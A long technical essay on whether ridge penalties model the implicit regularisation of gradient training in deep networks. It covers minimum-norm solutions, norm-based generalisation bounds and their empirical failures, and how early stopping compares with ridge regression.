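# Ridge penalties as a model of implicit regularisation in deep neural networks, and where the model fails

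## Overparameterised networks, ridge regression and implicit regularisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly computing the loss, which measures how badly the network fits a set of labelled examples, and adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The training error is the error on these examples, and the test error is the error on new examples from the same source. A network generalises well if its test error is also low.

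Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples and can fit the training data in many different ways. Such models are considered risky in classical statistics, because a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit chance patterns in its training data. The usual remedy is regularisation, often an extra term in the loss that keeps the model simple. A ridge penalty, also called an L2 penalty, adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where the constant λ sets the penalty's strength.

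Overparameterised networks often generalise well without a penalty. Theorists attribute this to implicit regularisation, a preference among equally well-fitting solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. To study it, they commonly replace the network with a linear model or a kernel model (one that predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input) and use a ridge penalty to represent the effect of gradient training. This is attractive because ridge regression, unlike a deep network, has an exact solution, but it is sound only where gradient training and a ridge penalty lead to nearly the same solution.

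### Networks that memorise random labels

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width, without a penalty, on two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. Wider networks had far more room to overfit, yet their test error kept falling, even once they had more parameters than training examples. The researchers then tried to provoke overfitting by randomising five per cent of the labels on a smaller training set, but test error still fell with width.

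Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, applied a randomisation test from statistics to standard image-recognition networks. They trained each network twice, once on the real labels and once on a copy of the data in which every image had a random label. They expected training on the random labels to stall or slow down badly, because those labels have no relation to the images. But with the same settings and learning-rate schedule, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and took only a small constant factor longer.

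Their CIFAR10 data held 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a network that guesses scores about 10 per cent. The largest gap between parameters and data among the convolutional networks belonged to a small version of Google's Inception network, with about 33 parameters per image. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without data augmentation (the practice of adding cropped or altered copies of the images):

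| Network | Parameters | Real labels, test, no weight decay | Real labels, test, weight decay | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 86.03 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 83.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 77.36 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 53.35 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
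| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 50.39 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The last two columns show memorisation without generalisation. Any measure that depends only on the size or flexibility of the architecture takes the same value for both runs, so it cannot explain why one network scores 86 per cent on new images and the other scores 10. The explanation has to involve the solution that training reaches on particular data.

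Weight decay shrinks all weights by a small factor at each step, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent to a ridge penalty on the weights. The weight-decay column shows that it changed test accuracy by at most 1.3 points. An explicit ridge penalty therefore does not explain why these networks generalised, and in a theory that includes one, the penalty represents an effect that training produces without it.

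On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, the full Inception network learned 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Explicit regularisation mattered more on this dataset. Test accuracy on the real labels was 59.80 per cent with every regulariser switched off, 67.18 per cent with weight decay alone, and 77.84 per cent with weight decay, data augmentation and dropout (which silences random units during training). On CIFAR10, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting the random labels, but Inception and the plain multilayer networks still fitted them.

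### Ridge regression and the minimum-norm solution

Linear regression is the one setting where the effect of gradient training is fully transparent. Put n training inputs, each a list of d features, into the rows of a matrix X, and their labels into a vector y. A linear predictor multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its predictions on the training data are Xw, where w is the vector of coefficients. Ridge regression chooses the w that minimises

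‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖², the squared norm, is the sum of the squared coefficients. Setting the gradient to zero gives the closed form

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

If d is larger than n and the training inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many vectors w satisfy Xw = y. The one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm solution, is w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. The ridge solution can also be written as w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks to zero. Statisticians call this limit ridgeless regression.

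Gradient descent on the squared error alone, with no penalty and w = 0 at the start, ends at the same place. The proof takes three lines:

1. The gradient of ‖Xw − y‖² is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), a weighted sum of the training inputs, so w always stays a weighted sum of them: w = Xᵀα for some vector α.
2. If training brings the error to zero, then also Xw = y.
3. Any other exact fit has the form w + v with Xv = 0. Then wᵀv = αᵀXv = 0, so ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

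The same argument holds for gradient flow, the idealisation of gradient descent with infinitely small steps that most of the theory uses. It also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which updates on one or a few examples at a time, because each update still adds multiples of some training inputs.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers a single training example with features 1 and 2 and label 1, so every pair of coefficients with x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 fits it. Gradient flow from (0, 0) travels in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1/5, 2/5), the minimum-norm solution. Ridge regression gives (1, 2)/(5 + λ), which is (1/6, 1/3) for λ = 1 and approaches (1/5, 2/5) as λ goes to 0. The pair (1, 0) fits just as well, but for a new input with features 1 and 0 it predicts 1, while the minimum-norm solution predicts 1/5. Both have zero training error, so the choice between them depends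 on the starting point and path of gradient descent. From a different starting point, gradient descent selects the exact fit closest to that point, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) point out in *Deep learning*.

### The argument behind the ridge model

The step from this small theorem to deep learning rests on four claims:

1. Gradient training selects a solution with a small norm.
2. The small norm explains why that solution generalises well.
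3. A ridge penalty selects nearly the same solution.
4. What holds for linear models carries over to deep networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues, an early source for this idea, suggested that optimisation was steering their wide networks towards a solution of low "complexity", perhaps a low norm, and modelled that effect as weight decay on all the weights. They argued partly by analogy with a network that has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, which just multiplies two matrices. In such models, limiting the size of the weights controls generalisation even if the number of hidden units is unlimited. They said they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was.

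The claim about gradient training is a theorem for linear least squares started at zero. Real networks start from random weights, and their output is not linear in those weights, so applying the theorem to them requires further argument.

The link between small norm and good generalisation is shakier, even for linear models. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel model, solving directly for the minimum-norm solution, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. A ridge penalty did not improve it. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the test error halved to 0.6 per cent while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. The two norms belong to different feature spaces, so the comparison leaves open whether the smallest norm is the best choice within one space. It does show that norm alone is not a reliable way to compare models. Sterkenburg, Herrmann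 and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue more generally that the theorems of classical learning theory connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no theorem does the same for the low norm of an individual model. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, is more optimistic about linear regression. He holds that standard norm-based bounds can explain generalisation there once one knows that gradient flow minimises the norm. Both can be right about the mathematics, since those bounds cover the class of all predictors below a given norm. But the bounds are useful only if some predictor with a small norm fits the data exactly, which depends on the data, not on gradient descent.

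A ridge penalty picks nearly the same solution, and the match becomes exact as λ goes to zero. For a positive λ, the natural counterpart is gradient descent stopped early. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites ten comparisons of the two, the oldest from 2007.

The argument depends mostly on transferring results from linear models to deep networks, and theorists defend this step in two ways. First, if a network is wide enough and starts from suitable weights, the weights barely move in training and the network acts as a linear model in its parameters, so the theorem about least squares applies almost unchanged. Second, theorists treat linear models as physicists treat the harmonic oscillator, as a solvable case that builds intuition. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *There Will Be a Scientific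 Theory of Deep Learning*, and they ask that such theories make predictions that experiments can refute.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, analyse ridge regression to understand how overparameterised models such as neural networks can do well with a vanishing or even negative penalty. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat the fine-tuning of large pretrained models as ridge regression on fixed features, because the features often hardly change during fine-tuning. They also report contrary evidence from an experiment with language models, in which updating the features gave substantially better results than training a final linear layer, and they add a nonlinear model to cover this case.

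There is good reason to doubt that the minimum-norm result for linear models holds for neural networks in general. Most networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For a single ReLU unit trained on squared error, Vardi reports a proof that the implicit regularisation of gradient flow cannot be expressed as minimising any non-trivial function of the weights. The minimum-norm result holds only approximately, in that the solution gradient flow reaches has at most twice the smallest possible norm. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies networks of one or two such units and attributes the difference from linear models to a data-dependent selection of examples. This selection occurs because an example on which a unit outputs zero contributes no gradient to that unit's weights. Rudoler, Tan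 and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, observe that rigorous analysis is still mostly confined to simple settings, in the hope that its conclusions extend to others. They estimate the equivalent penalty from a trained network's gradients instead of assuming one.

### Three penalties with one name

Theorists also use the term "ridge penalty" for penalties on three different objects. These penalties agree in the simplest case but differ as the model gains layers, as the cases from linear regression to language models show.

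In linear regression, the penalty applies to the coefficients w, which completely determine the predictor. Moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most ‖w‖r, so a small norm limits how sensitive the predictor is to its input.

In a kernel model, the penalty applies to the fitted function. A kernel k(x, x′) scores the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature vectors, which come from a fixed feature map and can be infinitely long. The fitted function is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), and the penalty is λ αᵀKα, where K holds the similarities among the training inputs. The penalty equals λ times the smallest sum of squared feature coefficients that produces f, so kernel ridge regression is ordinary ridge regression on these features.

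For a very wide network that stays close to its starting point, the kernel features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and the coefficients are how far each weight has moved. The kernel norm therefore measures movement from the random start, while weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. A network that has not moved has a kernel norm of zero but may have a very large sum of squared weights.

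In a multilayer network the penalty usually applies to the weights in every layer, and its effect on the function is harder to see. Neyshabur and colleagues worked it out for one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let u be the vector of weights into a hidden unit and v the weight out of it. Multiplying u by a positive constant and dividing v by the same constant changes the penalty but not the network's output. With ‖u‖ = 4 and v = 1 the sum of squares is 17, and with ‖u‖ = 2 and v = 2 it is 8, for the same function. In general ‖u‖² + v² is at least 2‖u‖|v|, with equality only when ‖u‖ = |v|, so this holds at every unit of a network that minimises the penalised loss. The penalty is then proportional to the sum of ‖u‖|v| over the units. Rescaling each unit so that ‖u‖ = 1 turns this into a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights.

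Penalising a sum of absolute values favours different solutions from penalising a sum of squares. In Zhao's example with one training point, minimising the sum of squares gives (1/5, 2/5), which uses both features, while minimising the sum of absolute values gives (0, 1/2), which drops the first. The squared penalty on the weights of a ReLU network acts like a sum of absolute values over its hidden units, so it can switch many of them off. If the hidden layer is infinitely wide and fixed, and the squared penalty applies only to the outgoing weights, the network reduces to a kernel method.

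## Norm-based generalisation bounds and how they fare on trained networks

Statistical learning theory gave theorists a mathematical reason to expect networks with small weights to generalise well. It supplies generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how far the test error can exceed the training error. Classical bounds depend on the number of parameters, so they guarantee nothing for a network with far more parameters than training examples. Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights instead, so they can give a strong guarantee for a model with millions of parameters if its weights are small.

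### The bound for linear predictors

The Rademacher complexity of a class of predictors measures how well its members can fit noise. Here the class is all linear predictors w·x whose coefficient vector has norm at most B, on inputs of length at most R. Each of the n training inputs gets a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. For each draw of the signs, some predictor in the class has outputs that agree with them best, and the complexity is the average of this best agreement over all draws.

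1. The agreement of a predictor w with the signs is (1/n) Σ σᵢ w·xᵢ, which equals (1/n) w·(Σ σᵢxᵢ).
2. The best w points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ and has norm B, so its agreement is (B/n)‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖.
3. The average of ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖² is Σ‖xᵢ‖², because the cross terms cancel over the random signs. This is at most nR², so the average of ‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ is at most R√n.

The complexity is therefore at most BR/√n. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the average test loss exceeds the training loss by at most 2BR/√n, plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample. With B = 10, R = 1 and 10,000 examples, 2BR/√n is 0.2. This bound does not depend on the number of features. No such guarantee holds for the class of all functions a large network can compute, because large networks can fit random labels, but one might hold for a subset with small norms.

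Multiplying w by ten changes none of a classifier's decisions but multiplies the bound by ten. Bounds for classification therefore divide by the margin γ, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any wrong class. The bound becomes BR/(γ√n) plus the share of training examples with a margin below γ.

### Bounds for deep networks

Peter Bartlett carried this reasoning over to neural networks in 1998. For networks of sigmoid units, he proved a guarantee that depends on the size of the weights into each unit and not on the number of weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro extended the idea to deep ReLU networks in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015). Their proof peels off one layer at a time, and each layer multiplies the bound by its norm and by a further factor of two. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity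 of Neural Networks* (2018), replaced the repeated doubling with the square root of the depth. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, restate a bound of this kind for L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L:

R √L · ‖W₁‖_F ‖W₂‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F / √n.

Here ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. With one layer, the formula reduces to the linear bound. Limiting the sum of squared weights, as a ridge penalty does, also limits this bound, because for a fixed sum the product of the layer norms is largest when all the norms are equal.

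The width of the network does not appear in the bound, but the product of Frobenius norms can be very large. If each weight matrix has rank 100 and all its nonzero singular values equal one, its Frobenius norm is 10. Ten such layers give a product of 10¹⁰, so the bound is vacuous until n exceeds 10²⁰.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky reduced this growth in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). They used the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector, which is 1 in the example. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, give a close relative of their bound. Apart from constants and a small confidence term, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus

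√( R² L² h ln(Lh) · Φ / (γ² n) ), where Φ = (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖²) · Σ ‖W_l‖_F² / ‖W_l‖².

- R is the largest length of an input, as in the linear bound, and n is the number of training examples.
- γ is the margin. A network that separates its training examples widely has a smaller bound.
- The product of squared spectral norms limits the network's sensitivity. Moving the input by a distance r moves the output by at most r‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖.
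- The ratio ‖W_l‖_F² / ‖W_l‖² lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix. It is small if the layer acts mainly along a few directions.
- L is the depth and h the width. The factor L²h ln(Lh) comes from the proof, which adds random noise to every weight and checks that the output moves by less than the margin allows.

The 2017 bound can also measure part of each layer's size as its distance from a reference matrix chosen before training, such as the initial weights.

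Rescaling a hidden ReLU unit changes the layer norms but not the network's function. The path norm avoids this defect. For one hidden layer and one output, it is Σ‖u‖|v|, the sum that a ridge penalty on all the weights reduces to. For a deeper network, it is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to an output, squaring the products, adding them up over all paths and taking the square root. A single forward pass gives the sum if every weight is squared and every input is set to one.

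### Bounds that are too large or move the wrong way

These theorems are correct, but an upper bound on the error is vacuous unless it is below 100 per cent. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a recent norm-based bound for two ordinary image classifiers. For a small convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50 per cent, the bound was about 3 × 10⁸ per cent. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84 per cent, it was about 4 × 10²¹ per cent.

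A bound that is too large by a constant factor could still rank networks correctly, so researchers also checked whether norms increase with the gap between training and test error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained thousands of convolutional networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, and compared more than 40 measures with this gap. Several norm-based measures correlated negatively with it, so the network with the smaller norm often had the larger gap. Measures of how far one can perturb the weights before training error rises did better.

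The MNIST kernel fits of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues show the same reversal in a linear model, where the fit with the larger norm had half the test error. If the feature vectors have length one, the norm divided by √n, with n = 60,000 training images, is about 0.9 for the worse classifier and 1.6 for the better one.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that the weights moved further from their initial values as the training set grew. The leading norm-based bounds increased with this distance, although the test error fell.

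In minimum-norm linear regression, a norm-based bound can stay constant while the test error falls. Suppose the labels are exactly w*·x, the d features are independent standard normal variables, and the number of training examples n is smaller than d. The minimum-norm solution is the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs. On average, its squared norm is (n/d)‖w*‖² and its squared test error is (1 − n/d)‖w*‖². More data raises the norm and lowers the error because the fit recovers more of w*. The bound is the norm times the input radius, divided by √n. A typical input has length about √d, so the bound is about ‖w*‖, the size of a typical label, for every n, even as the true error approaches zero when n nears d.

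Norm-based bounds usually rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training and test error are close for every model in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a more general limitation of such guarantees. They constructed a high-dimensional linear classification problem in which gradient descent generalises well, but any two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even if the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces. For a typical training set, reversing the sign of the noise in every input gives another equally likely data set, on which the trained classifier is almost always wrong despite its low test error. A uniform convergence bound must allow for this pairing of classifier and data set, so it must be loose. Knowing the implicit regularisation exactly would therefore not make such a bound useful on this problem. The result does not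 rule out other kinds of bounds.

### The path norm of a ResNet-50

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether a measure stays stable when the network's performance does. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with between 100 and 50,000 training images. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. SGD with momentum moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, while Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The test error hardly differed between the three settings, but the path norm did:

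| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm with few images | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | about 100,000 | falls steadily, faster than the test error |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | falls and rises |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by about four orders of magnitude |

Changing the optimiser at the same learning rate changed the measure about a million-fold. Their version of the path norm is divided by √n, which alone lowers a curve by a factor of about 22 between 100 and 50,000 images. The rest of the change comes from the weights.

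The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted its data. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD reached perfect training accuracy after about 27 epochs (passes through the data), and the path norm then declined slowly from around 500. Adam needed about 114 epochs, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. Zhang and Louis suggest that the usual classification loss keeps pushing the scale of the outputs upwards even when every training example is classified correctly, and that Adam amplifies this effect.

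In another experiment, they trained networks with SGD on 10,000 images and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones. A useful measure should rise as the task gets harder. The path norm rose at a learning rate of 0.1 but fell at 0.001.

They then compared many measures on three architectures and two datasets. For each pair of training runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point, they computed the ratio between the two values of a measure. These are the typical ratios, converted from their logarithmic scores:

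| Measure | Typical ratio between runs with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Norm of all the weights | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation (Frobenius norm) | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | 10²⁰ |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 10²⁸ |

The parameter count is perfectly stable only because training does not change it, so stability alone does not make a measure a good explanation. The products of the layers' norms that appear in the bounds for deep networks are by far the least stable measures.

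Zhang and Louis agree that optimisers select different functions and that a good measure should register this, but they argue that it should not change greatly when the test error and the predictions stay nearly the same. The path norm can be large even for a harmless function, because two hidden units with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel exactly but can add any amount to the norm. The path norm corrects for rescaled units but not for cancelling ones. A capacity bound would be more informative if it used the smallest norm with which any network could compute the same function, but nobody has an efficient way to find that for a deep network.

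Part of the variation may be unrelated to the function the network computes. ResNet-50 contains normalisation layers, which make its output insensitive to the scale of many of its weights. In a small normalised network, Zhang and Louis raised the path norm by many orders of magnitude with almost no effect on the test error.

### A norm's growth depends on the solution

As a possible cause, they point to their own theorem about linear regression in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (Zhang and Louis, 2025), which separates the norm that selects the solution from the norm that the researcher measures. The ℓ_p norm of a weight vector w is (Σ|w_j|^p)^(1/p). It is the Euclidean norm for p = 2 and the sum of absolute values for p = 1, and lowering p favours solutions that use fewer features. They take the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_p norm, for 1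 < p ≤ 2, and ask how its ℓ_r norm changes with the number of examples.

The answer depends on how r compares with 2(p − 1). The following argument for p below 2, a simplified form of their proof, assumes that only a few features matter, that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that their number d grows in proportion to n:

1. The coefficient of feature j in the selected solution is roughly proportional to |c_j|^(1/(p−1)), where c_j is the sum over the training examples of feature j times the label.
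2. For a relevant feature, c_j grows like n. For an irrelevant one it is a sum of random terms and grows only like √n.
3. With enough data, the relevant coefficients settle at a constant size. Each irrelevant coefficient then shrinks like n^(−1/(2(p−1))).
4. There are about n irrelevant features, so their joint ℓ_r norm changes like n^(1/r − 1/(2(p−1))).

If r is larger than 2(p − 1), the exponent is negative, so the irrelevant features fade and the ℓ_r norm levels off. If r is smaller, the norm keeps growing. For p = 1.9 the threshold is 1.8, so the ℓ₁ norm grows like n^0.44. For p = 1.1 the threshold is 0.2, so every ℓ_r norm with r of at least 1 levels off. In experiments with 50,000 features, one of them relevant, and p = 1.5, the change came near 1,400 examples, close to the prediction. With 50 relevant features it came later.

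This matters for neural networks because researchers usually don't know which norm, if any, training minimises. Zhang and Louis also trained diagonal linear networks, a simple layered model in which the scale of the initial weights acts like a choice of p, and the norms followed the predicted patterns. When the labels were noisy, one of the norms kept growing at a larger learning rate but moved towards a plateau at a smaller one. A training setting can therefore change the trend of a fixed norm even in an almost linear model.

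The theorem is only a partly convincing explanation of the ResNet-50 results. It shows how a change of optimiser could turn a falling or flat curve into a rising one. But beyond the transition the growth exponent is at most 1/2, so 500 times more data multiplies a norm by at most about 22, far too little to account for a gap between 0.1 and 100,000. The theorem also assumes squared loss and independent Gaussian features, and Zhang and Louis offer the link to deep networks only as an analogy.

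### Bounds that use the distance from initialisation

One response to these failures is to measure the weights from where they started, because that distance is often much smaller than the norm of the weights. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, apply this idea to the path norm of a network with one hidden layer. For one output, their measure is

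κ = Σ |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁽⁰⁾‖,

where w_j holds the weights into hidden unit j, w_j⁽⁰⁾ their initial values and v_j the weight out of the unit. The bound has one term for what the output layer can do with the random initial features, and a second proportional to κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, κ is at most the Frobenius norm of the change in the hidden weights times the norm of the output weights, which is the quantity that several earlier bounds used. It can be much smaller. If each of m output weights is 1/√m and only one hidden unit moves, κ is smaller by a factor of √m.

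Lei and Xie trained such networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7 on 13,007 MNIST images, and aeroplanes and cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest MNIST network had 262,144 hidden units and more than 200 million weights. With all constants included, their bound stayed below 1, the largest possible value of the loss, at every width on both datasets. None of the earlier bounds they computed did. κ barely changed with width and was much smaller than the ordinary path norm.

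Lei and Xie's result is progress because it gives a meaningful norm-based bound for a heavily overparameterised network, but it covers only a small part of the original puzzle. Random guessing is wrong half the time on a two-class task, so a bound just below 1 would still allow a useless classifier. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, so these networks did not have to memorise their data. Short training also keeps the weights close to their initial values, where a wide network resembles a kernel model. The result therefore supports a penalty on distance from initialisation much more than a penalty on the total size of the weights. In Zhang and Louis's runs with ResNet-50, DenseNet and Network-in-Network, this distance was less stable than the path norm, which suggests that the approach will not carry over easily to deep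 networks trained for longer. Lei and Xie also prove a nearly matching lower bound on the complexity of their function class, so a much sharper generalisation bound would need to use more than these norms.

### Bounds computed on a surrogate model

Bazinet and colleagues avoid measuring the trained network's complexity altogether. They train a second model, the surrogate, for which a tight bound is available, and then count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled images that neither used in training. The error of the original network is at most the error of the surrogate plus the rate of disagreement, with an allowance for chance in both. These bounds, in per cent, hold with 99 per cent confidence:

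| Surrogate | Network on MNIST | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random part of the data | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed to a very short description | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Random weights drawn around a pretrained network | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Trained on a small set of selected examples | 3.90 | 57.13 |

These bounds are all useful guarantees about real networks, and none of them uses the norm of the original network. But they guarantee that its error is low without explaining why. The tightest is in effect a test on held-out data, because the guarantee comes from the surrogate's error on examples it was not trained on. The bound for the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate is close to a held-out test too. That surrogate was pretrained on half of the training set, and the compressed update that followed, about 0.03 kilobytes in size, improved it only marginally if at all.

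Zhang and Louis found a related weakness in earlier compression bounds. The term meant to measure the network's complexity barely changed as the training set grew, and a large part of the bound came from the errors that compression introduces on the training data.

An alternative to norm-based bounds uses the probability that an architecture with random weights already fits the training labels. The higher this probability, the lower the bound. The bound ranks MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty and falls with more data at about the right rate. The probability is estimated with a Gaussian process, the infinitely wide limit of the network, so the estimate leaves out any features that a finite network learns. The bound is also the same for SGD and Adam. On this account, the preference for solutions that generalise comes mostly from the architecture, and gradient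 descent needs to add little implicit regularisation.

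## Linear regression: early-stopped gradient descent against a ridge penalty

In linear regression, one can directly compare gradient training with a ridge penalty. Gradient flow started at zero and ridge regression with λ decreasing from infinity to zero both follow paths of solutions from zero to the minimum-norm fit. Both paths have exact formulas, so one can calculate how far apart they are between those endpoints. Norm-based bounds cannot show whether a ridge penalty is a good substitute for gradient training, because they apply to every predictor with small weights, whatever procedure found it.

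### Shrinkage along each direction of the data

The formulas are simplest in coordinates that suit the data. The covariance matrix of the training inputs, XᵀX/n, has eigenvectors at right angles to each other. The eigenvalue s of an eigenvector is the average squared component of the inputs along it, so a large s marks a direction in which the data vary a lot. Write u for the model's coefficient along an eigenvector with s above zero, and û for the value of u that fits the training labels best. The mean squared error is then a constant plus the sum of s(u − û)² over all eigenvectors, so each direction behaves like a separate problem with one unknown:

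1. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error changes u at the rate s(û − u). Starting from zero, it reaches u = (1 − e^(−ts)) û at time t.
2. Ridge regression minimises s(u − û)² + λu². Setting the derivative to zero gives u = s/(s + λ) · û.

The penalty here is added to the mean squared error, so this λ is 1/n times the λ in the earlier closed form. Along eigenvectors with s = 0, both methods leave the coefficient at zero.

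Each method multiplies the best fit by a factor between 0 and 1. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, match the two factors by setting λ = 1/t, so that longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. The ridge factor becomes ts/(1 + ts), and both factors then depend only on the product ts. These are the values for λ = t = 1:

| Eigenvalue s | Gradient flow: share fitted | Ridge: share fitted | Gradient flow: share left over | Ridge: share left over |
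|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.905 | 0.909 |

The two methods nearly agree in weak directions, because both factors are close to ts when ts is small. In strong directions, gradient flow fits much more completely. At ts = 4, ridge leaves about eleven times as much of the least-squares fit unfitted as gradient flow does. This ratio grows with s, because the remainder falls like e^(−ts) for gradient flow but only like 1/(ts) for ridge.

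A different matching rule does not remove the difference, because no single λ reproduces all three gradient-flow values. Lowering λ to 0.075 makes ridge fit 98 per cent at s = 4, but ridge then fits 57 per cent at s = 0.1, six times as much as gradient flow.

After k steps of gradient descent with step size η, the factor is 1 − (1 − ηs)^k, which is close to the gradient-flow factor at time t = ηk if the steps are small. At s = 1, ten steps of size 0.1 give a factor of 0.65, compared with 0.63 for gradient flow.

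### The exact penalty of early stopping

Early stopping does equal a quadratic penalty exactly if the penalty may differ between directions. Let q be its strength along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. Equating the ridge factor s/(s + q) with 1 − e^(−ts) gives

q = s/(e^(ts) − 1).

For t = 1, q is 0.075 at s = 4, 0.58 at s = 1 and 0.95 at s = 0.1. As s goes to zero, q rises towards 1/t, so the matched ridge penalty of 1/t penalises every direction as strongly as early stopping penalises only the weakest.

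In matrix form, the gradient-flow solution at time t is the unique minimiser of

(1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + wᵀQw, where Q = V S (e^(tS) − I)⁻¹ Vᵀ.

The columns of V are the eigenvectors and S is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. For k steps of gradient descent, (I − ηS)^(−k) replaces e^(tS). An ordinary ridge penalty would have Q = λI. Here Q depends on the training inputs, so different training inputs change the penalty even if the training time stays the same.

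With normally distributed noise, ridge regression is the best estimator when the prior on the true coefficients is normal with the same variance in every direction, whereas early stopping is best when the prior is normal with variance proportional to 1/q. At t = 1, that variance is about 13 times as large in a direction with s = 4 as in one with s = 0.1. Early stopping therefore suits problems where the directions in which the inputs vary most also matter most for the labels.

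Rudoler and colleagues used this case to check their method for estimating an unknown penalty from a trained model. They generated 1,000 examples with 10 independent normal features, drew the 10 true coefficients from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, and added noise with standard deviation 1 to the labels. They ran gradient descent from zero on the full dataset and stopped at step 500. If the stopped weights minimise the loss plus wᵀQw, the gradients of the two terms must cancel there. This gives 10 equations, one per weight, but Q is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 distinct unknown entries.

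They obtained more equations by keeping the inputs, drawing new coefficients and noise, and training again to step 500. Ten such runs were enough to recover the whole matrix, which matched the formula. With a single run, they could fit only a diagonal matrix, which has 10 unknowns. This matrix differed from Q, yet when they used it as an explicit penalty and trained without early stopping, they got exactly the same weights. Many penalty matrices give the same gradient at a given w, so a penalty that reproduces one trained model may not match the effect of early stopping on other labels.

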